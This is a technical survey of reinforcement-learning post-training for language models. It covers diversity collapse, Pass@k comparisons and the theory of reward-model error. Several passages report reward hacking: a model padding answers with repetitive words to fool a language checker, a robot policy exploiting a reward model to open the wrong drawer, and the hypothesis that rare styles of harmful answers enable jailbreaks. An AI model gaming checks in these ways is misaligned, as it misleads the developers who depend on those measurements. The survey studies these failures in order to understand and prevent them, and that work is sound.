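| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the GRPO run, single-answer accuracy more than tripled, but Pass@256 fell by about a sixth and the share of valid solutions fell by 43%. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct, so it can stay the same while a model loses most of its solutions to a problem.

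The measured loss of diversity depends heavily on the starting point. Zhou and Li measure the PPO run from step 50 and find that diversity falls by 67%. Measured from the base model, it rises slightly over the same run. They chose step 50 because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format, so much of the early gain probably came from learning the format. Their strongest evidence of a real loss is therefore that, on the 58 problems the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of solutions found fell from 56% to 29%.

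### Where in the reply the loss occurs

Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and the first operator. To reach 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, some solutions open with "4 ×" and others with "5 −". They measured how much training lowered the probability of each token in valid solutions. Under PPO, the log probability fell by 4.50 nats per token in the opening and by 0.28 in the rest. A fall of 4.50 nats makes a token about 90 times less likely, and a fall of 0.28 about 1.3 times. Under GRPO, it fell by 8.08 nats per token in the opening and by 0.71 in the rest.

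Zhou and Li also tested whether the trained model could still finish solutions it no longer started. In the PPO run, the step-50 model had used 28 openings that never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. When given one of these openings, the later model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier model, a difference within the margin of error. Over all the openings they tested, including ones that the model had never used, the later model's rate was 21%. In this puzzle, training mostly removed the model's habit of starting in certain ways, and the model could still do the arithmetic that follows.

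Prompting the model to try a different method raised the share of solutions it found from 11.1% to only 12.5%. Blending layers 20 to 28 of the final model with their step-50 weights raised the share to 15.2% without lowering accuracy.

On longer mathematics problems, the calculation after the opening is harder, and Zhou and Li describe it as a second bottleneck. The openings still become less varied. On one school problem about baking cookies, 10 of the base model's 59 correct replies worked backwards from the final number. After direct reinforcement learning, none of the 64 replies did, and 53 set up the same equation.

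In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) trace entropy collapse to early overconfidence at a few decisive tokens. They report that a KL penalty on about 5% of tokens is enough to sustain diverse reasoning. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add up each token's contribution to the change in entropy and find that the decreases consistently outweigh the increases.

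### What token entropy misses

High entropy can also hide a collapse. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that reason before each of several actions. Their reasoning kept varying in its wording but came to depend less and less on the situation. To detect this, Wang and colleagues split the variety of the reasoning Z over situations X into two parts:

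H(Z) = H(Z|X) + I(X;Z)

H(Z|X) is the randomness in the reasoning when the situation is fixed, and the mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the situation. Suppose there are eight equally common situations. One agent picks at random from the same 16 stock passages in every situation, while another picks at random between two passages that it uses only in that situation. The total variety H(Z) is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, for both. For the first agent, H(Z|X) is also 2.77 and the mutual information is zero. For the second, H(Z|X) is only 0.69 and the mutual information is 2.08. Logging entropy for a given input would therefore make the first agent look more diverse.

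Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information with a retrieval test, trying to match each piece of reasoning to the situation it came from. With the stock passages, the match would succeed one time in eight, the rate expected by chance. In the training runs in *RAGEN-2* (2026), this score fell well before the agents' success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to situations in which every attempt earns nearly the same reward. The reward then gives almost no gradient, and the update is dominated by the KL penalty and entropy bonus, which don't depend on the situation, so an entropy bonus can contribute to the collapse.

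More entropy doesn't reliably improve reasoning either. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that two methods for encouraging varied answers, R1-Zero-Div and DQO, raised entropy substantially without a matching gain in performance. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and Pass@64 during training ranged from 0.59 on one mathematics benchmark to −0.32 on a test of instruction following. Entropy correlated much more closely with the variety of word sequences, at 0.88 on average.

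### Do base models overtake trained ones?

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can do is a decline in Pass@k at large k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

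Lucky guesses could inflate such a result, because a wrong argument sometimes reaches the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest school-mathematics problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid sampled argument for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at sampling solutions that the base model could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

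Pass@k can fall at large k even if most problems become easier. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability p = 5% per attempt, and training raises p to 80% on 90 of them and lowers it to 0.1% on the other ten. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%, but Pass@128 falls from 99.9% to about 91%. The decline comes entirely from the ten problems where p dropped far below 1/128.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a fall in aggregate Pass@k does not reliably show whether a model has gained new abilities. If training makes five problems newly solvable and loses ten, Pass@k falls by the same amount as if it had lost five and gained none. The paper attributes the fall to overtraining. Even one correct answer in a typical group of eight suggests that the model would already almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, since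 a success rate of only 2% per attempt gives a Pass@256 of 99.4%. Further updates on that problem can raise single-answer accuracy, but they add almost nothing to Pass@k at large k and continue to concentrate the policy.

Zhou and Li's results partly fit that explanation. In their PPO run, Pass@256 rose until step 50 and then fell, and no problem that the model missed at step 50 became solvable later. But their experiment with supplied openings shows that a solution can disappear from hundreds of samples while the model is still able to complete it, so Pass@k measures what a model is likely to produce rather than everything it is able to do.

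The value of k at which base models overtake RL-trained models varies widely. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with one update per batch was still six points ahead of the base model at k = 64. In Gai and colleagues' experiments, GRPO was ahead at 1,024 samples and behind at 8,192. Sampling settings may explain some of this variation. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and Jin and colleagues at 1.0. A lower temperature makes likely tokens likelier, which probably helps a base model more because its outputs are more random.

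*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both Pass@1 and Pass@256 over the base models in the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Its method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, adds teacher guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model learned. This shows that a training pipeline containing reinforcement learning can exceed the base model's limit. The result is compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues, who also found that learning from a stronger teacher adds new reasoning patterns.

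### How much of the loss is due to reinforcement learning

The most detailed measurements are for Olmo 3, because its developers released the model after each training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures how much the final answers vary in meaning on 15 tasks, excluding the reasoning before them. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without sampling from the model.

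| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both finished models. The paper attributes the Think version's steep drop to its training on the outputs of only two teacher models.

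But the table understates how much diversity reinforcement learning can remove. A late training stage can remove only the diversity that earlier stages have left. On school mathematics, where the Instruct model still had some diversity, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. The models trained only with reinforcement learning hardly improved on these problems, answering 50% to 61% correctly against 56% for the base model. A policy that has changed little will keep most of its diversity, so the 93% is weak evidence about reinforcement learning that succeeds.

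Zhou and Li compare two models on six mathematics benchmarks. Direct reinforcement learning on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 38% to 51% and reduced the entropy of the first calculation by 30%. In Olmo 3, which had already been through supervised tuning and DPO, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 51% to 61% and reduced this entropy by 10%. Accuracy rose by similar amounts, but entropy fell much less in Olmo 3. The two models also differ in their data and training settings, so the earlier tuning may not explain the difference.

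Some of the lost diversity is wrong answers that the model no longer gives. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* estimates how much of the drop remains when only correct answers count. The share is about 83% on a test of instruction following, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and less than 10% on another.

The narrowing that remains matters most to people who sample a model many times. The paper compares two Olmo models that both answer about 49% of algebra problems correctly. The model trained only with reinforcement learning had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the other model.

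## Why a small average reward error can cost a great deal

Mode collapse can happen even when the reward is exactly right. Most rewards are slightly wrong, and the harm depends on how the error is distributed across outputs. A proxy reward can be slightly wrong on every output, or exact on nearly all outputs and badly wrong on a few. The average error can be the same in both cases, but only a small error on every output guarantees a small loss in true reward.

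### A small error on every output

Suppose the proxy reward r̂ differs from the true reward r by at most ε on every output. Let a be the output with the highest true reward and b the output with the highest proxy reward. Then

r(a) ≤ r̂(a) + ε, because the error at a is at most ε

r̂(a) + ε ≤ r̂(b) + ε, because no output has a higher proxy reward than b

r̂(b) + ε ≤ r(b) + 2ε, because the error at b is at most ε

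So r(a) − r(b) ≤ 2ε, and a policy that always gives b has a regret of at most 2ε. The policy's behaviour can still change completely. In the drinks example, the reward for coffee is 0.04 higher than the reward for tea. A reward model that is off by 0.03 on each drink could rank tea higher. The best policy would then switch from always suggesting coffee to always suggesting tea, and would lose only 0.04 by the designer's standard.

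The same reasoning covers policies that haven't finished training. Any policy's expected proxy reward is within ε of its expected true reward, so if training raises the proxy by Δ, the true reward rises by at least Δ − 2ε. For an agent that collects a reward at each of T steps, the errors can add up, so the bound on regret becomes 2Tε.

Developers can rarely use this guarantee in practice. If a checker that returns 0 or 1 accepts even one wrong answer, ε is 1 and the regret bound is 2, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. With a learned reward model, developers can't inspect every possible reply, so they can only measure the average error on a sample.

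### One large error on a rare output

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B. A is correct, and its true and proxy rewards are both 1. B is wrong and has a true reward of 0, but a flaw in the proxy gives it 1.01. The reference policy produces B one time in a million.

The average error under the reference policy is 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who scored 100,000 replies sampled from that policy would have a 90% chance of never seeing B, and would then measure an error of zero. Yet a policy that maximises expected proxy reward always gives B, which has a proxy reward of 1.01 instead of 1 and a true reward of 0.

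A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. At the penalised optimum, the odds of B against A are 10⁻⁶ × e^(0.01/β).

| β | Share of B | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001% | 1.0000 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 1.0002 | 0.98 |
| 0.0007 | 62% | 1.0062 | 0.38 |
| 0.0005 | 99.8% | 1.0100 | 0.002 |

Always giving B instead of A raises the proxy reward by 0.01 and adds a penalty of β × ln(10⁶), or 13.8β. The gain equals the penalty at β = 0.00072. Halving β from 0.001 to 0.0005 therefore changes B from a rare reply to nearly the only one, while the expected proxy reward rises by only 1%.

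The β needed for protection depends on the size of the flaw, which the designer doesn't know. If the proxy had given B a reward of 2, B would overtake A at β = 0.072, and the common setting of 0.001 would offer no protection. If the proxy were a pass-or-fail check that accepted both replies, B would tie with A, and B's share of the target would stay at one in a million for any β.

These shares describe the target distribution. Shang and colleagues prove that policy gradient can take longer to find an output the rarer it is at the start, so training might never reach B.

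Testing on samples from the reference policy gives each error the wrong weight. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* describes the right weighting for a KL-penalised policy as an average over the reference policy's outputs, with weights that grow exponentially with reward. At β = 0.0005, the trained policy gives B about a million times the weight that the reference policy does, so an error that did not show up in testing accounts for almost all of the trained policy's behaviour.

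### How maximisation selects errors

The proxy in this example has a single flaw of a chosen size, but ordinary noise produces similar results when there are many outputs to choose from. Suppose each output's true value is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the proxy adds an independent standard normal error. The errors average zero, so the proxy is unbiased.

The highest proxy score among a million outputs is 6.9 on average. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of n standard normal draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 4.87 for a million draws. The proxy score is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, so its standard deviation is √2, and its expected maximum is 4.87 × √2 = 6.9.

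We should expect the winner's true value to be half of that, because true value and error have the same distribution and we know only their sum.

| Outputs searched | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

With a million outputs, the error averages zero across all of them but 3.4 for the one the search selects, because the search favours large positive errors just as strongly as high true values.

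In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show that when the true value and the error are both normally distributed around zero, an output's expected true value is its proxy score multiplied by the true value's share of the total variance. For example, if the error has a quarter of the variance of the true value, the output with the highest proxy score is worth on average 80% of that score. They call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

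Under these assumptions, a wider search always finds a better output on average, though not as good as its score suggests, so the true reward cannot fall as the proxy rises. The true reward can fall if the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, or if they grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on replies in which longer answers were always better. Such a model would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping.

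Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. It holds for any unbiased estimates, whether or not they are normally distributed. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and t the option that is truly best. The estimate for w is at least as high as the estimate for t, and the true value of w is at most that of t, so w is overestimated by at least as much as t. Because the estimates are unbiased, the overestimate of t averages zero, so the overestimate of w averages at least zero.

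Smith and Winkler found that when ten options have equal true value and their estimates have independent normal errors, the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 1.54 standard deviations on average. The regret is zero despite this disappointment, because all ten options are equally good.

The disappointment also mostly disappears when true values differ by much more than the errors. It is 0.22 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, compared with 0.85 for three equal options. Errors that all the options share do less harm because they don't change the ranking, as when a reward model overrates every reply to a prompt by the same amount.

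### What a low test error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when a reward model's accuracy on its data guarantees a good policy. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that data leads to a policy with regret below a limit L. They express error and regret as fractions of their possible range. An error–regret mismatch occurs when a reward model meets the error limit but leads to a policy with regret of L or more.

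Their positive result is that data giving every possible action some probability is safe if ε is small enough. But the required ε is tiny because it shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest action. For a single choice among outputs, it has to be below roughly L times that probability. In the example with A and B, keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error below about one in ten million, and the actual error is ten times that. A language model with 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens gives the rarest a probability of at most 10^−500, so no realistic test could show that the error is small enough.

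In the negative result, for a fixed ε, the data is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and its outputs make up less than ε of the data. The proof constructs a reward model that is exact everywhere except on those outputs, which it scores far too highly. The model's average error stays small because those outputs are rare in the data.

In some problems no data distribution is safe. Suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies, and no two of them ever produce the same output. Their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one has a share of ε or less. If ε is 1%, a hundred such policies are enough.

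In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be rare in the reward model's training data, so a mistaken high score for it would barely affect the average error.

Regularisation, including the KL penalty, does not remove the problem. With a penalty, the trained policy is guaranteed only to have lower regret than the reference policy, if the data covers everything, the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalised true reward, and ε is small enough. Fluri and colleagues also prove that RLHF with a KL penalty and a reward model trained on pairs of replies from the reference policy can still produce high regret if, for every prompt, some bad reply is rare enough under that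 policy. They expect this condition to be common, since a language model gives most possible replies a tiny probability.

The example with A and B shows why the penalty fails. At β = 0.1, B overtakes A only if its proxy reward exceeds 2.38, so the flaw would have to be larger. But an error of that size on B adds only 2.4 millionths to the average error. As a reply gets rarer, the error needed to outweigh the penalty grows logarithmically, while the weight of that error in the average falls in proportion to the reply's probability. For any fixed β, an error on a rare enough reply can therefore outweigh the penalty while adding almost nothing to the average error.

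This argument puts no limit on the proxy reward. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, training with the penalty can raise the odds of one output over another by a factor of at most e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so a bad reply that starts with a probability of one in a million could reach only about 2%. At β = 0.001 the limit is e^1000, which is too large to give any practical protection.

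Fluri and colleagues analyze the worst case. One bad reward model is enough to make a data distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. They write that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that it is still unknown how many of the failures seen in practice come from this mechanism. Their suggestion that this mechanism may explain jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, is therefore a hypothesis.

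*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) found that, in simulated environments, a learned reward that had given good results could fail when reused to train new policies from scratch. The severity of the failure seemed to depend on the reward model's design and training data.

### Penalties that grow faster with rarity

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how much regret is unavoidable when a reward model has a given mean squared error on replies from the reference policy. They study how to pick a good reply at inference time, but the objectives are the same as in training. The unavoidable regret depends on coverage, C, which measures how far a good policy is from the reference. If the good policy always gives one reply, C is 1 divided by the probability of that reply under the reference policy.

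For any method, there are problems in which regret is at least a quarter of √(C × mean squared error). Suppose the best reply has a reference probability of 1% and the reward model's typical error is 0.01. Then C is 100 and the mean squared error is 0.0001, so regret can be 0.025 or more, which is at least 2.5 times the typical error.

The KL penalty can fail to come within a constant factor of this limit, whatever the value of β. A penalty based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each reply's probability, reaches it. For a policy that always gives a reply with reference probability p, the KL divergence is ln(1/p) and the χ² divergence, in the form Huang and colleagues use, is (1/p − 1)/2. For B, the KL divergence is 13.8 and the χ² divergence is about 500,000.

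The χ² penalty's faster growth matters because a rare reply can have a large error that barely affects the average. If the typical error (the root mean square) is ε, a reply with probability p can have an error of up to ε/√p. For a one-in-a-million reply, that is a thousand times the typical error. The logarithm in the KL penalty grows too slowly to offset it. In the example, a χ² penalty with β = 0.0005 would leave B with 0.002% of the probability, compared with 99.8% under KL. However, the χ² penalty holds back rare good replies just as strongly as rare bad ones.

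Huang and colleagues also analysed best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. N controls how hard the method searches. In the example, best-of-N returns B whenever B is in the sample, which happens 0.1% of the time with N = 1,000 and 63% with N = 1,000,000. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good reply, but the worst-case regret from reward errors grows in proportion to √N. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, as the theory predicts.

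How bad best-of-N looks depends on how one measures reward error. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, count how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two typical replies is better, rather than measure the average error. They argue that this suits reward models better, since developers train them on comparisons and best-of-N uses only their ranking of replies. Under this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal if the goal is to win comparisons against the reference policy, but reward hacking at large N remains. In the example, this measure is also close to zero, because B disagrees with A in only two pairs per million.

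### Common errors that an average hides

A test can miss even a common error. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that judges success from camera images. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. In the rest, it mostly achieved little.

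Luo and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that the reward model scores a random success above a random failure. Accuracy was 0.850 over all failures, but only 0.539, barely better than chance, when successes were compared only with wrong-drawer attempts. The other failures, which made up 83% of the total, were easy to recognise and kept the average high.

Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6 points, and the latter change was within the margin of error. The pattern also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer attempts rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials after training against Robometer. A developer who checked only the reward model's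 overall accuracy and the robot's success rate would have missed the problem.

A test on the right cases can catch this problem before training. Under a KL penalty, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Luo and colleagues used this rule on a block-stacking task to predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong block. Training increased wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two.

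### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

The errors so far are harmful because they are large at particular outputs. A separate question is whether a proxy ever ranks two policies in the wrong order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy has higher expected proxy reward than another but lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

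Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning a policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two expected rewards is the same for every policy. The reason is easiest to see for a single choice among outputs, where both expected rewards are linear in the output probabilities. Unless the two functions increase in the same direction or one of them is constant, some small change to the probabilities raises one and lowers the other.

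Skalse and colleagues illustrate hackable rewards with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must act deterministically, but hackable if it can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

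Limiting the comparison to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, because those sets also contain open regions. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action. Policies that choose only between A and B do lie on a line, so a proxy that isn't indifferent among them must either match the true reward's ranking or reverse it. The paper also extends the main theorem to errors in a simulator, where an agent can exploit wrong predictions about what its actions will do. Even for a finite set of policies, a safe imperfect simulator may not exist.

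Hackability doesn't measure how much true reward is lost when the proxy ranks two policies wrongly. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy differs only in giving the middle one 0.51. Always choosing the middle output earns a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.51. Choosing the best output 50.5% of the time and the worst otherwise earns 0.505 under both. The proxy is hackable because it ranks the first policy higher, but choosing that policy over the second loses only 0.005 of true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Their theorem rules out a perfect guarantee for almost any imperfect proxy, but the 2ε bound can still limit the loss of true reward.

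### The connection with mode collapse

If a policy always gives one output, its average reward error is that output's error. If it chooses evenly among 100 outputs with independent errors of similar size, the errors mostly cancel, and their average is typically a tenth as large. Errors that the outputs share, such as a bonus for length, don't cancel.

Concentration alone doesn't raise the expected loss. Suppose ten replies all earn a proxy reward of 1, but one has a true reward of 0 and the others have a true reward of 1. A policy that spreads evenly over the ten loses 0.1 on average. If sampling noise makes the policy settle on one reply at random, it has a one in ten chance of losing 1, so its expected loss is also 0.1. But if the bad reply's proxy reward is 1.01, a policy that maximises the proxy always gives that reply and loses 1.

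The extra loss arises because a flawed score determines where the policy concentrates. The KL-penalised objective treats a mistaken lead in score the same as a real one. If B in the two-output example had been a second correct answer, the move from A to B would still have been mode collapse, but with no loss of true reward.

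## Which reward errors policy gradient amplifies

A perfect optimiser would exploit any error that changes which output scores highest. A real run starts from a particular policy and stops after a limited number of updates, so the errors that alter those updates matter most. Shang and colleagues classify errors by whether they slow the rise in true reward, barely affect it, or speed it up.

Their theorems cover a simplified case with one prompt, a finite list of outputs, exact gradients and very small steps. Each output y has a feature vector φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the model's parameters. The logit then rises at the rate

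Σ p(z) a(z) ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where the sum runs over all outputs z, and p(z) and a(z) are the probability and proxy advantage of z. If the feature vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, only the output's own term, p(y) a(y), is left. That is the separate-logit update from earlier. In a language model, the features change during training, the gradient comes from samples, and training on one prompt affects others. The theorems therefore need checking by experiment.

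### Errors with little effect

Exact gradient steps never lower the expected proxy reward J, so an output whose proxy reward is below J at the start has a negative advantage throughout training, and its own term in the gradient always pushes its logit down. Suppose J starts at 0.3 and a reply with a true reward of 0.2 gets −0.5 from the proxy. The reply would lose probability even if the proxy gave it the correct reward, so the error hardly matters.

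The exception is an error that underrates the best output, because the policy then moves away from the output it should learn. Training can still work if other outputs are equally good. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3-7B kept writing in English but added repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with a correct checker.

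Errors on very unlikely outputs also have little effect, at least for a while. Suppose the proxy is wrong only on a set of outputs Z. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and training on the true reward give nearly the same policy up to time T if the starting probability of Z is at most

2ε / (Δ e^(10B²T))

Here ε is the largest difference allowed between the two policies, Δ is the largest reward error and B is the length of the longest feature vector. The guarantee weakens exponentially with training time T. For ε = 0.01, Δ = 1 and B = 1, the largest starting value of Z that it covers is about 10^−6 at T = 1 and 4 × 10^−11 at T = 2. At T = 63, the time it took to reduce wrong answers from 20% to 1% in the earlier three-output example, the limit is about 10^−275.

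The bound is strict because it must cover rare outputs that share features with common ones. When each output has its own logit, rare overrated outputs gain probability far more slowly. In the earlier example, exact gradients without a KL penalty would take about 50 million units of time to raise the probability of the overrated reply B from one in a million to 50%.

### Why underrating a mediocre output can help

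Mei and colleagues showed that a policy trained with exact gradients can take a long time to leave a mediocre output. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can become trapped there even if it starts out spread over several outputs. In one of their simulations, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1. The starting probabilities below make J exactly 0. The last column shows what happens if the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1.

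| Output | Starting probability | Push on logit, true reward | Push on logit, mediocre output underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best output's. In a numerical solution of the equations, the best output takes more than 30,000 units of time to reach a probability of 50%. When the mediocre output is underrated, the best output takes about 9 units.

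By the theorem, the time lost to the mediocre output grows without limit as the best output's starting probability p shrinks. Training on the true reward takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13), and training on the flawed proxy takes at most on the order of 1/p. These powers are close, so the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows only tenfold when p becomes 10^13 times smaller. The simulated gap is much larger, and the simulation falls outside the theorem's conditions. When the mediocre reward is 0.8, the theorem requires the bad outputs to start with between 4% and 8% of the probability, but in the simulation they start with 45%.

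Swapping the two rewards makes the error harmful under the same dynamics. Suppose the second output has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 0.8. The proxy still ranks the best output first, so a policy that fully maximised it would have no regret. But training moves almost all the probability to the overrated output, where it stays for more than 30,000 units. The expected proxy reward rises from 0 to about 0.8, while the expected true reward falls from −0.9 to nearly −1. An overrated output can therefore do harm without being the proxy's optimum, provided it starts out common and its proxy reward is above the policy's average.

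### Partial credit

Designers often create this error on purpose by rewarding partly correct work. Suppose a reply must satisfy two constraints, and the starting policy meets the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time, independently. With half a point for each constraint, the expected reward J is 0.475. Replies that meet only the easy constraint make up 85.5% of all replies and have an advantage of 0.025. If each combination of constraints had its own logit, the log-ratio of fully correct replies to easy-only replies would initially grow at 0.002 per unit of time. With a reward of 1 for meeting both constraints and 0 otherwise, it would grow at 0.081, about 36 times as fast.

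Shang and colleagues tested this by adding pairs of constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, to ordinary prompts and training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. When one constraint was initially much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easy one with partial credit but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the model was initially about equally likely to satisfy either constraint, both rewards tended to work.

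Even in the setting where the all-or-nothing reward beat partial credit, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because success depended on sampling enough fully correct replies early on. With some other pairs of constraints, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. In earlier work the researchers cite, models that almost never succeeded at first did better with partial credit followed by a switch to all-or-nothing rewards.

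Some kinds of partial credit leave the best policies unchanged. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards each segment of a reasoning trace for the points it reaches in a reference solution. A reply that reaches a later point gets full credit for the earlier points it no longer needs, so a failed attempt can't outscore a success that took another route. If some policy can always reach the goal, this reward has exactly the same optimal policies as a reward for the final result alone. This rules out one kind of reward hacking, but it doesn't rule out stalling. Training got stuck on a reward of half a point per constraint, even though that reward also has the same optimal policies as the all-or-nothing reward.

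### Rewards that barely differ

A policy stalls on a mediocre output because nearly everything it samples earns the same reward. A reward model can cause the same stall from the start by giving the policy's usual outputs nearly equal scores. With separate logits and exact gradients, J rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, Σ p(o)² a(o)², which is at most the variance of the reward over the policy's outputs, Σ p(o) a(o)². If all the scores lie within 0.01 of each other, the variance is at most 0.000025, so J rises by no more than that per unit of time.

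Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a version of this for any model that chooses tokens with a softmax. The time needed to raise either the proxy or the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better reply higher. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues also construct the opposite case, a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but trains quickly because it gives one good reply a much higher score than the rest.

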